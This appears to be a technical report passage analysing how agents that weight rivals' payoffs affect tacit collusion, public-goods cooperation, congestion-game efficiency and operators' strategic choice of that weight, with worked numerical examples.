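*Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2018) illustrates the threat with a prisoner's dilemma like the earlier one, except that a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. Under a strategy called grim trigger, a player cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. If both players follow it, a player who defects first gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3).

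Whether that is worth it depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. It is lower if the player is impatient or the game may end before the next round. A loss of 2 in every later round is equivalent to a loss of 2δ/(1−δ) now, which is larger than the gain of 1 if δ is above ⅓.

The same comparison works for any repeated game. Let $u^C$ be an agent's objective in each round of collusion, $u^D$ its objective in the round when it cheats, and $u^P$ its objective in each round of punishment. Grim trigger deters cheating if δ is at least

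$$\delta^* = \frac{u^D - u^C}{u^D - u^P}$$

Economists use the critical discount factor, δ\*, to measure how easy collusion is. A lower δ\* means that less patient agents can collude.

An agent that puts weight λ on its rival's profit gains less from cheating, because it counts the rival's losses. This lowers δ\*, the minimum discount factor at which collusion can be sustained. But agents that value each other's profits also compete less aggressively after collusion breaks down, so the punishment for cheating is milder, which raises δ\*. An agent may also be unwilling to punish, because that would hurt a rival it cares about. Which effect matters most depends on how the agents compete.

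### Identical goods sold on price

In the earlier market with identical goods, two colluding sellers split a joint profit of 36, so each has an objective of 18 + 18λ, and one that undercuts slightly takes almost the whole 36. After that, both sell at cost and earn zero, whatever λ is below 1. The punishment is therefore as harsh as it would be between selfish sellers, and only the temptation shrinks:

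$$\delta^* = \frac{36 - 18(1+\lambda)}{36 - 0} = \frac{1-\lambda}{2}$$

The critical discount factor falls from 0.5 for selfish sellers to 0.25 at λ = ½, and to 0 at λ = 1. In this market, a weight that does not affect one-off prices makes collusion much easier. If *n* sellers each put weight λ on the others, the critical discount factor is δ\* = (1−λ)(*n*−1)/*n*, so five sellers need a δ of at least 0.8 if they are selfish and 0.4 if λ = ½.

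Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel (2006), in *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion*, studied this kind of market when identical firms own passive stakes in one another. A passive stake gives a share of the rival's profit but no say in its decisions. In one of their examples, two firms each own 25 per cent of the other, a controlling owner holds the remaining 75 per cent of each, and the monopoly profit is 100. Under collusion, each controller receives 50. If one firm undercuts, its controller receives 80 and the other controller receives 20. The first controller receives more than 75 because some of the profit paid to the rival returns through the firm's stake in it. The critical discount factor is therefore 1 − 50/80 = 0.375, which matches the formula for λ = ¼.

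Gilo and colleagues prove that when one firm increases its stake in another, collusion never becomes harder in this model, but often it becomes no easier either. The firm with the strongest incentive to cheat, which they call a maverick, determines whether the group can collude. A larger stake makes collusion easier only if every maverick has a direct or indirect stake in the investing firm and the firm it invests in is not a maverick. Since a firm with no stake in any rival is always a maverick, one such firm cancels the effect of all the other firms' stakes. The same is true of agents whose objectives put weight on rivals' payoffs. If four of five sellers put λ = ½ on all their rivals and the fifth is selfish, δ\* stays at 0.8.

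Adding a firm usually makes collusion harder, but it can also make collusion easier when firms own stakes in each other. If every firm owns 10 per cent of every other, adding a fifth firm makes collusion harder, but adding a seventh makes it easier. Profits pass through more firms as the network grows, so the effective weight each firm puts on a rival's profit rises from 1/6 with six firms to 1/5 with seven.

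Controlling owners may also invest in rivals directly. If two firms have no stakes in each other, the earlier ownership formula gives λ = 0.4 for a controller with 50 per cent of one firm and 20 per cent of its rival. Reducing the controlling stake to 40 per cent would raise λ to 0.5 without any new investment in the rival. Gilo and colleagues suggest that Ford may have encouraged collusion in car rental by reducing its stake in Hertz from 55 to 49 per cent shortly after acquiring a passive stake in Budget.

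The result that a new stake never hinders collusion has an exception. Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel (2005) showed, in slides presenting the same work, that if a firm's controller already owns part of a rival, a stake by that rival in the firm weakens the firm's incentive to collude. Suppose that in the last example, before the controller sells any shares, the rival buys 25 per cent of the controller's firm. When the firm cheats, the rival now receives some of the proceeds, and the controller gets a share of those. The effective λ falls from 0.40 to 0.36, and the firm's critical discount factor rises from 0.30 to 0.32.

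Benndorf and Odenkirchen (2021) tested the basic prediction in a laboratory. When the same participants met repeatedly, firms with stakes in each other colluded more. But average prices also rose with the size of the stakes when participants met only once, contrary to the prediction that one-off prices stay at cost. A model in which players sometimes make mistakes can explain this. If that explanation is right, a price war between agents that make mistakes would be milder than the formula assumes, and δ\* would not fall as far.

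### Sellers that choose quantities

When sellers choose quantities, putting weight on a rival's profit makes the punishment for cheating milder by almost as much as it reduces the temptation to cheat. In the earlier market with *A* = 12, two colluding sellers supply 3 units each and earn 18 each. If seller 2 keeps supplying 3 units, seller 1's best choice is to supply (9−3λ)/2 units, which is 4.5 if it is selfish (λ = 0) and 3.75 if λ = ½. Under grim trigger, both sellers then return to the one-off equilibrium forever.

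| λ | Objective in collusion | Objective when cheating | Objective in punishment | One-time gain | Loss in each later round | δ\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.00 | 20.25 | 16.00 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 0.529 |
| 0.5 | 27.00 | 27.56 | 26.45 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| 0.9 | 34.20 | 34.22 | 34.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.500 |

In general,

$$\delta^* = \frac{(3+\lambda)^2}{\lambda^2 + 14\lambda + 17}$$

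which falls from 0.529 at λ = 0 towards 0.500 as λ approaches 1. The gain and the loss both contain the factor (1−λ)², and it cancels out of the ratio. At λ = 1 itself, neither seller wants to cheat and they don't need a threat.

Most of the harm to buyers from this weight therefore occurs without collusion. At λ = ½, each operator earns 17.6 in the one-off equilibrium and 18 under collusion, so colluding would add little profit.

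Malueg's *Collusive Behavior and Partial Ownership of Rivals* (working paper 1990, journal version 1992) first analysed these opposing effects for two firms with equal stakes in each other. According to Gilo and colleagues, Malueg found that the stakes' overall effect on collusion is ambiguous in general. Pal and Petrakis's *Asymmetric Passive Cross Ownership and Tacit Collusion* adds that the stakes always make collusion easier in Malueg's model if demand is linear or concave. Pal and Petrakis's own formula for two equal stakes of *s* matches the one above when λ = *s*/(1−*s*), so stakes of one third correspond to λ = ½.

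With convex demand, the effect of λ on δ\* can change direction. If buyers take 1/*p*² units at price *p* and each unit costs 1 to make, δ\* falls from 0.530 for selfish sellers to 0.483 at λ = ½, but rises again to 0.490 at λ = 0.9. Past some point, raising λ reduces the punishment for deviating proportionally more than it reduces the gain from deviating.

Pal and Petrakis show that unequal stakes can have the same effect even with linear demand, when firms bargain over how to divide the collusive profit. In their example, one firm owns 10 per cent of its rival and the rival owns 42 per cent of it. If the firm with the smaller stake has 40 per cent of the bargaining power, adding one percentage point to both stakes makes collusion harder, but the change is negligible, with δ\* rising from 0.51342 to 0.51346. Making the stakes more unequal while keeping their average the same has a larger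 effect, raising δ\* to 0.517. Both effects depend on how the firms split the profit. If they divide it so that their owners' payoffs keep the same ratio as under competition, higher stakes always make collusion easier and inequality between the stakes has no effect.

Gilo and colleagues believe that the weaker temptation usually outweighs the softer punishment in practice, since firms would otherwise have no incentive to invest in rivals. That argument isn't very strong, because they acknowledge that David Flath had already shown that a stake can be profitable without any collusion if sellers respond to a rival's higher price by raising their own. Firms might therefore buy stakes to soften everyday competition, whatever the effect on δ\*.

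Most sellers that compete on price offer products that differ somewhat. For the loose substitutes in the earlier price table, the same steps give δ\* = (3−λ)²/(λ²+2λ+17), which falls from 0.529 at λ = 0 to 0.342 at λ = ½ and approaches 0.2 as λ approaches 1. In both this market and the quantity market, selfish sellers charge 4 above cost in one-off competition, and colluding sellers charge 6 above cost. At λ = ½, the one-off markup rises to 4.8 in the price market and 5.14 in the quantity market, so the price sellers still lose more if collusion breaks down.

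### Agents that can help each other

Many repeated dealings between agents are more like an exchange of favours. In a donation game, each agent decides in every round whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by *c* and raises the other agent's payoff by a larger amount, *b*. Maor and Solan's prisoner's dilemma is a donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, plus a fixed payment of 1 to each player.

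If both help, each agent's objective is (1+λ)(*b*−*c*). An agent that accepts help without returning it gets *b* − λ*c*, and when neither helps, both get zero. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Kinship can hinder cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, derive the result:

$$\delta^* = \frac{c-\lambda b}{b-\lambda c}$$

In this model, the weight λ is the genetic relatedness of two individuals, but it can equally represent altruism between strangers. A higher λ always makes cooperation easier. Once λ exceeds *c*/*b*, each agent prefers to help even without the threat of punishment.

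| Game | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical goods, price competition | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| Loose substitutes, price competition | 0.529 | 0.450 | 0.342 | 0.225 |
| Identical goods, quantity competition | 0.529 | 0.516 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 | 0.333 | 0.143 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the two agents are alike. When they differ, a modest weight can destroy cooperation that selfish agents would have sustained.

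### When a caring agent will not punish

Suppose agent 1 can give agent 2 a benefit of 5 at a cost of 1, while agent 2 can give agent 1 a benefit of 4 at a cost of 3. If both help in every round, agent 1's operator earns 3 per round and agent 2's earns 2. A selfish agent 2 could save 3 once by not helping, but under grim trigger it would then lose 2 in every later round, so it helps only if δ is at least 0.6. Agent 1 needs a δ of only 0.25, so selfish agents can cooperate if δ is at least 0.6.

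A small weight makes this easier. If both agents have λ = 0.1, agent 2 needs a δ of 0.53, and as λ approaches 0.2 the requirement falls to 0.46. But above 0.2, agent 1 wants to help whatever agent 2 does. At λ = 0.3, agent 1 loses one unit by helping but values agent 2's benefit at 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so its threat to stop helping is no longer credible. Agent 2 still loses by helping in any single round, because it gives up 3 units for a benefit to agent 1 that it values at 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Agent 2 therefore stops helping, since agent 1 will help it anyway.

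Agent 1's operator then loses 1 in every round instead of earning 3, and agent 2's operator earns 5 instead of 2. Their combined earnings fall from 5 to 4. Grim trigger can't restore full cooperation until λ exceeds ¾, when agent 2 also helps regardless.

Concern for the other agent makes cooperation easier to sustain if the agent tempted to cheat has it, but harder if the agent that has to make the threat does. If only agent 1 has λ = 0.3, cooperation collapses in the same way. If only agent 2 has it, agent 1's threat remains credible and agent 2 is less tempted to cheat, so δ\* falls from 0.6 to 0.38.

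Bernheim and Stark (1988) made a similar argument about relatives in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, challenging the view that altruism makes group interactions more beneficial or leads families to allocate resources better. They argued that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal. They also argued that altruists are easy to exploit, which can leave everyone worse off, partly because an altruist may do something undesirable to discourage later exploitation. For instance, a supplier unwilling to let a struggling retailer fail might tie up its cash in stock it doesn't need so that the retailer can't count on a rescue, and both would lose from the waste.

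Zhang and colleagues extend the unequal game to larger groups in which each agent's help benefits all the others. As λ rises, agents that lose little by helping, relative to the benefits, begin to help unconditionally, one after another. Each time, one fewer agent is left to punish a cheat, so δ\* jumps up. Between jumps, δ\* falls or stays level because the remaining agents are less tempted to cheat. When only one agent still needs a threat to make it help, no other agent is left to threaten it, and it can earn more than the unconditional helpers.

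They also simulated evolution on 200 islands of ten individuals, who inherited one of three strategies: always help, never help, or grim trigger. Individuals who moved between islands less often were more closely related to their neighbours. Without mutation, the share of helpful actions fell from about 0.7 to 0.2 as relatedness rose from 0 to 0.2, then climbed slowly to 0.5 as relatedness rose further. The recovery is hard to interpret because close relatives on an island also compete for places in the next generation.

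All of these results depend on how agents punish. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent always helps when helping is its best choice in a single round, and their simulation includes no punishment milder than grim trigger. In the two-agent game with λ = 0.3, a different punishment restores full cooperation. An agent that departs from the plan must help for one round without receiving help before both return to the plan, and the penalty starts again if it refuses.

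Withholding help for that round lowers agent 1's objective by only 0.5. If it forgives agent 2 too soon, then under the same rule it goes without help itself in the next round, which lowers its objective by 3.1. Agent 1 is willing to punish if δ is at least 0.16, and agent 2 is willing to cooperate and to accept its penalty if δ is at least 0.38. Selfish agents would need a δ of at least 0.6 under either scheme, so the weight makes cooperation easier after all, provided the agents can settle on a rule that also penalises forgiving too soon. Such a rule is more complicated than grim trigger, and agents that can't communicate may not find it.

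### Patience in practice, and the buyers

Many of these differences in δ\* are irrelevant for agents that change prices often. If an operator discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year and its agent resets prices daily, the daily discount factor is about 0.9997, so it makes no difference whether collusion requires 0.53 or 0.50. The thresholds matter more when the market may soon disappear, when cheating goes unnoticed for a long time, or when there are very many sellers. A hundred selfish sellers of identical goods need a δ of at least 0.99 to collude, and λ = ½ halves that threshold.

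Even when δ is above the threshold, collusion is only possible, not guaranteed. Competing in every round is also an equilibrium, and experiments are needed to determine whether learning algorithms learn to collude. In Maor and Solan, even a sufficiently patient agent must also think the other is likely enough to cooperate. Uncertainty about a rival's λ could cause the same problem as uncertainty about its patience.

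Buyers gain when sellers fail to collude, whereas failing to cooperate on a shared task is usually a loss. In the quantity market, consumer surplus is 32 if selfish sellers compete, 23.5 if sellers with λ = ½ compete, and 18 if sellers collude. Even if λ = ½ made collusion impossible, it would raise prices under competition, so buyers would be better off with selfish sellers unless those sellers colluded more than about 61 per cent of the time.

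The unequal donation game can also describe a market in which each agent helps the other by staying out of its home region. If agent 2 enters agent 1's region, it earns 3 and costs agent 1 a profit of 4. If agent 1 enters agent 2's region, it earns 1 and costs agent 2 a profit of 5. Patient selfish agents can divide the market, so that buyers in both regions face a monopoly. At λ = 0.3, under grim trigger, agent 2 enters agent 1's region and agent 1 stays at home. Buyers in agent 1's region then have two sellers, while those in agent 2's region still have one. If the agents were selfish and too impatient to collude, both regions would have two sellers.

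## Theory of shared resources: why caring agents can reach worse outcomes for the group

Sellers that care about each other can gain at their buyers' expense. In many other settings, such as when agents route vans over the same roads, run jobs on the same servers or draw water from the same reservoir, the people who gain or lose are mostly the agents' own operators. Agents that care about all the others then take into account most of the people affected, so more concern often makes the group better off. But agents that care about each other can also get stuck in an arrangement that selfish agents would abandon.

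### How much concern cooperation needs

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation becomes the best reply to cooperation once λ reaches ⅔. The pair can then earn a total of 6, instead of the 2 that selfish agents earn.

Apt and Schäfer use this kind of threshold to measure how strongly individual and group interests conflict in a game. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total payoff is a Nash equilibrium, where α is the multiple of the group total added to each player's own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator raises the defector's payoff by 2 and lowers the total by 1, from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 2. Converting with λ = α/(1+α) gives ⅔ again.

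A smaller weight also changes behaviour. Once λ passes ¼, an agent prefers to cooperate with a defector, because it gives up 1 and the other gains 4. Between ¼ and ⅔, each agent prefers to do the opposite of what the other does. If neither randomises, one cooperates and the other defects. The defector's operator then gets 5 and the cooperator's operator gets 0, so the cooperator's operator might reasonably prefer to have built a different agent.

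Agents in larger groups need to care somewhat more about each other to cooperate. Suppose each agent can pay into a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally among all of them. With four agents, an agent that pays in 1 loses ½ after getting its share back, while the other three gain 1.5 in total, so λ = ⅓ is enough. Ten agents need λ of about 0.44, and λ = ½ is enough for a group of any size.

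For the tragedy of the commons, in which agents overuse a resource that loses value with use, the selfishness level is infinite, but agents who care only partly about each other can still come close to the best outcome. Suppose two agents draw units from a pool, and each unit is worth 12 minus the total number drawn. The algebra is the same as for the two sellers in the earlier quantity market, so the agents earn 32 together at λ = 0, 35.3 at λ = ½ and 36 at λ = 1. At the level of use that maximizes their joint earnings, drawing slightly more barely reduces those earnings, so only an agent with λ = 1 refrains from it. Still, λ = ½ secures about four fifths of the possible gain, and here there are no buyers to lose from it.

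### Agents that share a limited capacity

Language-model agents often share something that can run out, such as the number of requests a software service accepts per minute. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, model this with *n* agents that each demand an amount $x_i$ of a resource with capacity *C*. If *X* is the total demand, each agent's reward is

$$R_i = x_i - \frac{\beta}{n}\max(0,\, X - C)$$

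Each unit of demand above capacity destroys β units of value, and the agents share the loss equally. If β is between 1 and *n*, overload hurts the group, but a selfish agent still gains by asking for more.

With five agents, a capacity of 20 and β = 1.6, each extra unit demanded once the resource is overloaded gives the agent that takes it 1 and lowers the payoff of all five agents by 0.32 each. The agent taking the unit therefore has a net gain of 0.68. If each agent can demand at most 10, all five selfish agents demand 10 and end up with 0.4 each, whereas they would have received 4 each if they had each demanded only 4.

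In Socially-Weighted Alignment, each agent instead maximises (1−*w*) times its own reward plus *w* times the average reward of the whole group. An overloaded group has no reason to demand more once

$$w \ge \frac{n-\beta}{n-1}$$

which is 0.85 in the example. That looks like a very high degree of concern, but the average gives each other agent only a fifth of *w*. In this report's terms the threshold is λ = 0.53, the 0.68 that the agent gains divided by the 1.28 that the other four lose. If congestion is more severe, with β = 3, the threshold drops to *w* = 0.5, or λ = 0.17. Above the threshold, agents cut back whenever demand exceeds capacity and ask for more whenever some is free, so every equilibrium uses the capacity exactly. How they divide it among themselves remains open.

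Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the prediction with five small language models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, in 20-step episodes. At β = 1.6, overload was frequent when *w* was low and fell sharply as *w* approached 0.85, though more gradually for some models. They also ran one model, Phi-3.5-mini, at β = 3. Its runs stayed overloaded when *w* was below 0.5 and were consistently safe at 0.5 and above.

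In these simulations, the language models proposed candidate demands. A formula scored them and picked the winner, so the results don't show whether a model would restrain itself if simply asked to consider the group. The formula also differs from the theory because its private score counts only the size of the demand and leaves out the agent's own share of the congestion penalty. If the group score is scaled by capacity, which Mumcu and Yilmaz give as an example, the tipping point depends on the largest demand allowed, and no single limit produces both 0.85 and 0.5. The simulations support a fairly sudden transition that comes earlier when congestion is worse, but they are weaker evidence for the exact threshold.

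### When neither agent will move first

In the capacity game, enough concern removes the bad outcome. It can also create one. Suppose two research groups' agents each choose a computing cluster, A or B, and the users of a cluster split its running cost. A job is worth 13 on A and 15 on B, but A costs 6 to run and B costs 18. The payoffs are:

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses A** | 10 for the agent, 10 for the other | 7 for the agent, −3 for the other |
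| **Agent chooses B** | −3 for the agent, 7 for the other | 6 for the agent, 6 for the other |

A selfish agent always chooses A. This earns it 10 rather than −3 if the other agent chooses A, and 7 rather than 6 if the other agent chooses B. Two selfish agents therefore earn 10 each, the best outcome available.

Now suppose that the agents care about each other and both start on B. An agent that moves to A gains 1 but leaves the other to pay the full 18, which lowers the other's payoff by 9. When λ is at least 1/9, neither agent will move alone, so both stay on B and earn 6. Raising λ further makes moving alone even less attractive. At λ = 1, each agent values their combined payoff, which would fall from 12 to 4 if one moved alone but rise to 20 if both moved together.

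The selfishness level of this game is zero, because the best outcome is already an equilibrium for selfish agents. That outcome remains an equilibrium at every positive λ. The measure depends only on whether some equilibrium gives the best outcome, so it is unaffected by the second equilibrium that concern for others has added.

Agents that can talk would easily escape this trap, since both want to move. Agents with a little foresight would also escape, because if one moves to A, the other's best reply is to follow. At λ = ½, the first mover's objective falls by 3.5 for one round and is then 6 higher in every later round, so it should move if its discount factor is above 0.37. Agents get stuck when each judges its options as if the other will stay where it is. Nash equilibrium is defined using that assumption, and many simple learning rules also rely on it.

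Milchtaich (2008) proved in *Comparative Statics of Altruism and Spite* that more altruism can lower a group's material payoff only if the equilibria involved are unstable, meaning roughly that a small departure from them sets off larger ones. If they are stable, the payoff rises or stays the same, so the result seems to rule such losses out.

The cluster game has an equilibrium that behaves as he warns. For any λ above 1/9, if both agents choose A with a particular probability, neither prefers one cluster to the other. Their average combined payoff at this equilibrium falls from 9.8 at λ = ½ to 9.3 at λ = 1. The equilibrium is unstable because if one agent becomes slightly more likely to choose A, the other should always choose A.

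By contrast, both agents choosing B is a strict equilibrium at every λ above 1/9, and its total is always 12. Concern makes it possible for the agents to stay at this outcome, though it doesn't make the outcome itself worse. Milchtaich's result therefore offers little reassurance about a group that starts on B.

### The worst equilibrium and the best one

Computer scientists study this problem through the price of anarchy, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means every equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Both ratios use material costs.

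Chen and colleagues examined several classes of games in which every agent puts the same weight on everyone else's costs. (Their α equals λ here.) The simplest is cost sharing, where agents choose facilities and the users of each facility split its cost, as with the two clusters. Suppose ten agents with λ = ½ all use a facility that costs 20, while another would cost 1 in total. Each pays 2. An agent that leaves would save 1, but the other nine would pay 2 more in total, which it counts as 1, so it has no reason to leave. The group therefore pays 20 times what it needs to. Selfish agents could be stuck with a facility that costs at most 10. As λ approaches 1, the possible waste grows without limit.

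Traffic and server loads fit a linear congestion game. Agents choose combinations of resources, and each resource's delay increases in a straight line with its number of users. The price of anarchy is

$$\frac{5+4\lambda}{2+\lambda}$$

which rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 at λ = 1. Caragiannis and colleagues first proved the bound, and Chen and colleagues give a three-agent example that reaches it exactly.

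In a server version of that example, each of three agents owns a large server, whose delay is 2 times the number of jobs on it, and a small one, whose delay equals the number of jobs on it. An agent can use its own two servers, or it can use both of the other agents' large servers and one of their small ones. If all three agents use their own servers, each has a delay of 3, for a total of 9. If they all use the others' servers, with two jobs on each large server and one on each small one, each has a delay of 9, for a total of 27.

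Suppose all three are abroad and one considers coming home:

| Who is affected | Change in delay |
|---|---|
| The agent that comes home | −1 |
| The others, on servers it joins | +5 |
| The others, on servers it leaves | −4 |
| Group total | 0 |

A selfish agent returns to its own servers because doing so saves it 1. In this game it prefers its own servers whatever the others do, so selfish agents always reach the best total. An agent with λ = 1 may not return, because the first return alone does not reduce the total. After that first return, a second would cut the total to 21 and a third would cut it to 9.

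At λ = 1, an equilibrium is an arrangement that no agent can improve for the group by acting alone. If reaching a better one takes several moves and the first harms the group, agents with full concern won't start, but selfish agents sometimes will because they ignore the harm. *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare* (2019) likewise observes that altruists get stuck differently from selfish agents.

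Concern for others helps when agents can reach the best arrangement without taking a harmful step. In a symmetric singleton congestion game, every agent chooses one resource from the same list. Suppose two agents can use a server whose delay equals its number of jobs or a slower one whose delay is always 2. Selfish agents may both use the first, with a delay of 2 each. With any positive λ, one of them moves to the slower server, because its own delay stays the same and the other's falls by 1. For these games the price of anarchy is 4/(3+λ), which falls from 1.33 at λ = 0 to 1 at λ = 1.

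The same is true when there are very many users and each is very small. For example, thousands of drivers might choose between two roads. The long road always takes 60 minutes, and the short one takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. Selfish drivers all take the short road, so every trip takes 60 minutes. At λ = ½, a third of them take the long road and the average falls to 46.7 minutes. At λ = 1, half do, and the average falls to its minimum of 45. No driver is large enough to leave another stranded by switching roads. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) reports that Chen and Kempe showed that the price of anarchy in such games falls as altruism rises.

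The best equilibrium also tends to improve. If all agents have λ = 1, the arrangement with the lowest total cost is always an equilibrium, since no change could lower the total further. Chen and colleagues derive upper limits on the price of stability that fall to 1 as λ approaches 1:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst equilibrium, linear congestion | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Best equilibrium, linear congestion (at most) | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
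| Worst equilibrium, cost sharing with ten agents | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| Best equilibrium, cost sharing with ten agents (at most) | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1 |
| Worst equilibrium, symmetric singleton congestion | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

Each of these figures is a maximum over every game in its class, and a different game may reach that maximum at each λ. The rise from 2.5 to 3 therefore doesn't mean that making the agents on a particular network more altruistic will slow it down by a fifth, or at all. The bounds also don't measure how often agents end up in the worst equilibrium. That depends on where the agents start and how they adapt, which has to be studied through experiments, including those that train agents on shared rewards.

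The worst-case bounds for cost sharing and linear congestion also hold for learning agents' long-run average cost, provided each agent does about as well, by its own objective, as its best fixed choice would have done. The singleton result, however, covers only equilibria in which agents don't randomise. If they do, the worst case is at least 2 whatever λ is.

### Concern for some of the group

An agent may care about some users of a shared resource and not others. A company's delivery vans, for example, might consider each other's delays and ignore everyone else's. Bilò lets each pair of agents in a linear congestion game have its own weight, provided that no agent cares more about another than about itself. The price of anarchy is then exactly 17/3, or about 5.7, which is worse than the 2.5 for selfish agents and the 3 for agents that care equally about everyone. Weights of 0 and 1 are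 enough to produce this value. If even one agent cares more about another than about itself, the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

*The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare* finds that when agents belong to tribes and care only about their own tribe's members, the price of anarchy is higher than when agents are all selfish or all care about everyone. This holds in all three kinds of game the paper covers, including traffic routing.

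When agents care about some of the others but not all, even the best equilibrium can be worse for the group than if every agent were selfish. Bilò puts the price of stability, the ratio of the group's total cost in the best equilibrium to the lowest possible total, at 1.58 for selfish agents. It can be at least 1.71 when the agents in each pair either count each other's payoffs fully (weight 1) or ignore them (weight 0).

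### Nearly aligned agents with one terrible equilibrium

Unlike the cluster game, an example in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) has no good equilibrium. Two agents each provide part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The quality of the whole service, *q*, is the lower of the two choices. The agents' goals are close to those of the users, who want *q* to be high. Each agent's payoff is *q*, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality or 2 if the choices were equal.

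If both choose 7, each gets 9. But agent 1 can do better by dropping to 6, which lowers *q* by 1 and raises its bonus from 2 to 4, for a payoff of 10. Agent 2 now gets only 6. It could match agent 1 and get 8, but it gets 9 by dropping to 5. Agent 1's best reply is then 4, and the undercutting continues. When one agent reaches 1, the other drops to 0 and gets 4, and the first follows because matching 0 gives it 2 instead of nothing. The process stops at the only equilibrium, where both choose 0, each gets 2 and the service is worthless.

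Each agent's payoff is always within 4 of what users want. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that allowing more quality levels can make this gap arbitrarily small relative to the range of qualities. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us* uses a version with qualities from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Both agents would get 111 at the highest quality, but both get 11 in the only equilibrium.

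Putting a weight λ on the other agent's payoff only partly helps here. With qualities from 0 to 7, an agent that drops from 7 to 6 gains 1 and lowers the other's payoff by 3, so both choosing 7 is an equilibrium from λ = ⅓ upward. But both choosing 0 remains an equilibrium too. An agent that raises its own quality from 0 loses 2 and gives the other a bonus of 2, without improving the service, so it won't do this for any λ below 1. For λ between ⅓ and 1, every quality level from 0 to 7 is an equilibrium if both agents choose it.

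Making the agents care more about users has the same limitation. If *q* counts at least twice as much in each agent's objective, neither wants to drop from 7. But when both are at 0, neither can raise *q* alone, so no amount of concern for users gives either agent a reason to move first.

Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that aligning each agent separately isn't enough to align the system they form. They also describe a remedy available to software but not to people. In a prisoner's dilemma, each operator can submit a program that reads the other program's code, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. It is an equilibrium for two selfish operators to submit this program, and their agents then cooperate without caring about each other. A similar program could hold both agents at quality 7. This works only if the two programs match exactly, and agents built by different firms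 usually won't have identical code.

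## Theory of choosing the weight: what a self-interested operator would build into its agent

Operators can get cooperation from programs that read each other's code, but they can also choose the weight λ. An operator that cares only about its own profit can gain from a nonzero weight if rivals can see it. The weight makes its agent pass up some profit, but rivals adjust to it, and their adjustment can add more profit than the agent passes up.

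Economists call this strategic delegation. In the standard model, each firm's owner first decides how to reward a manager. The managers then compete, each knowing the other's incentives. In early versions by Vickers (1985), Sklivas (1987) and Fershtman and Judd (1987, *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*), the manager's reward depends on the firm's own sales as well as its profit. In *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001), owners instead put a weight on the rival's profit, and this weight is λ.

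### Quantity competition rewards spite

In the quantity market with *A* = 12, two selfish agents supply 4 units each and earn 16 each. If operator 2 keeps its agent selfish, that agent supplies (12 − $q_1$)/2, cutting back half a unit for every unit agent 1 adds. Operator 1 would then do best if its agent supplied 6. Agent 2 would supply 3, and the operators would earn 18 and 9.

A selfish agent can't carry this out, because its most profitable response to a rival that supplies 3 is to supply 4.5. An agent with λ = −1 can, because it maximises the difference between the two profits, which in this market means supplying 6 whatever the rival does.

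Operator 2 can play the same game. If its agent has weight $\lambda_2$, that agent supplies (12 − (1+$\lambda_2$)$q_1$)/2, and operator 1's profit becomes

$$6q_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda_2)\,q_1^2$$

which is greatest at $q_1$ = 6/(1−$\lambda_2$). The two choices fit together when both weights are −⅓. Each agent then supplies 4.5, the markup falls from 4 to 3, and each operator earns 13.5.

(When the products are exactly identical, some unequal pairs of weights are equilibria too, such as −1 for one operator and 0 for the other. With any differentiation at all, only the equal pair survives.)

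Fershtman and Judd's sales bonus makes competition fiercer still. If managers maximise a mixture of profit and sales revenue, the equilibrium in this market puts a weight of 0.88 on profit and 0.12 on revenue, and each firm supplies 4.8 and earns only 11.5. When its rival adds a unit of output, a spiteful agent with λ = −⅓ cuts its own by a third of a unit, whereas a profit-maximising agent cuts by half. This smaller cut limits what the other operator can gain by making its agent more aggressive. A manager with a sales bonus sells more but still cuts by half a unit, so each operator can profitably push its agent further.

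### Price competition rewards concern

In the earlier price market for differentiated products, each seller sells *a* − $p_i$ + γ$p_j$. Here *a* = 12, twice the value used in the earlier price table, so prices also double. With γ = 0.5, selfish agents charge 8 and earn 64 each.

If agent 1 raises its price by one unit, a selfish agent 2 raises its own by a quarter of a unit, which sends some customers back to seller 1. Operator 1 therefore wants an agent that charges a little more than a selfish one would. Against a selfish rival, its best weight is about 0.26. When both operators choose, each picks

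$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma}{2-\gamma}$$

which is ⅓ here. The price rises from 0.667*a* to 0.75*a*, or from 8 to 9.

| | Quantity market, λ = −⅓ | Price market, λ = ⅓ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither operator adopts the weight | 16 each | 64 each |
| One adopts it | 17.3 for that operator, 13.0 for the other | 64.3 for that operator, 66.9 for the other |
| Both adopt it | 13.5 each | 67.5 each |
| Consumer surplus, neither → both | 32 → 40.5 | 128 → 112.5 |

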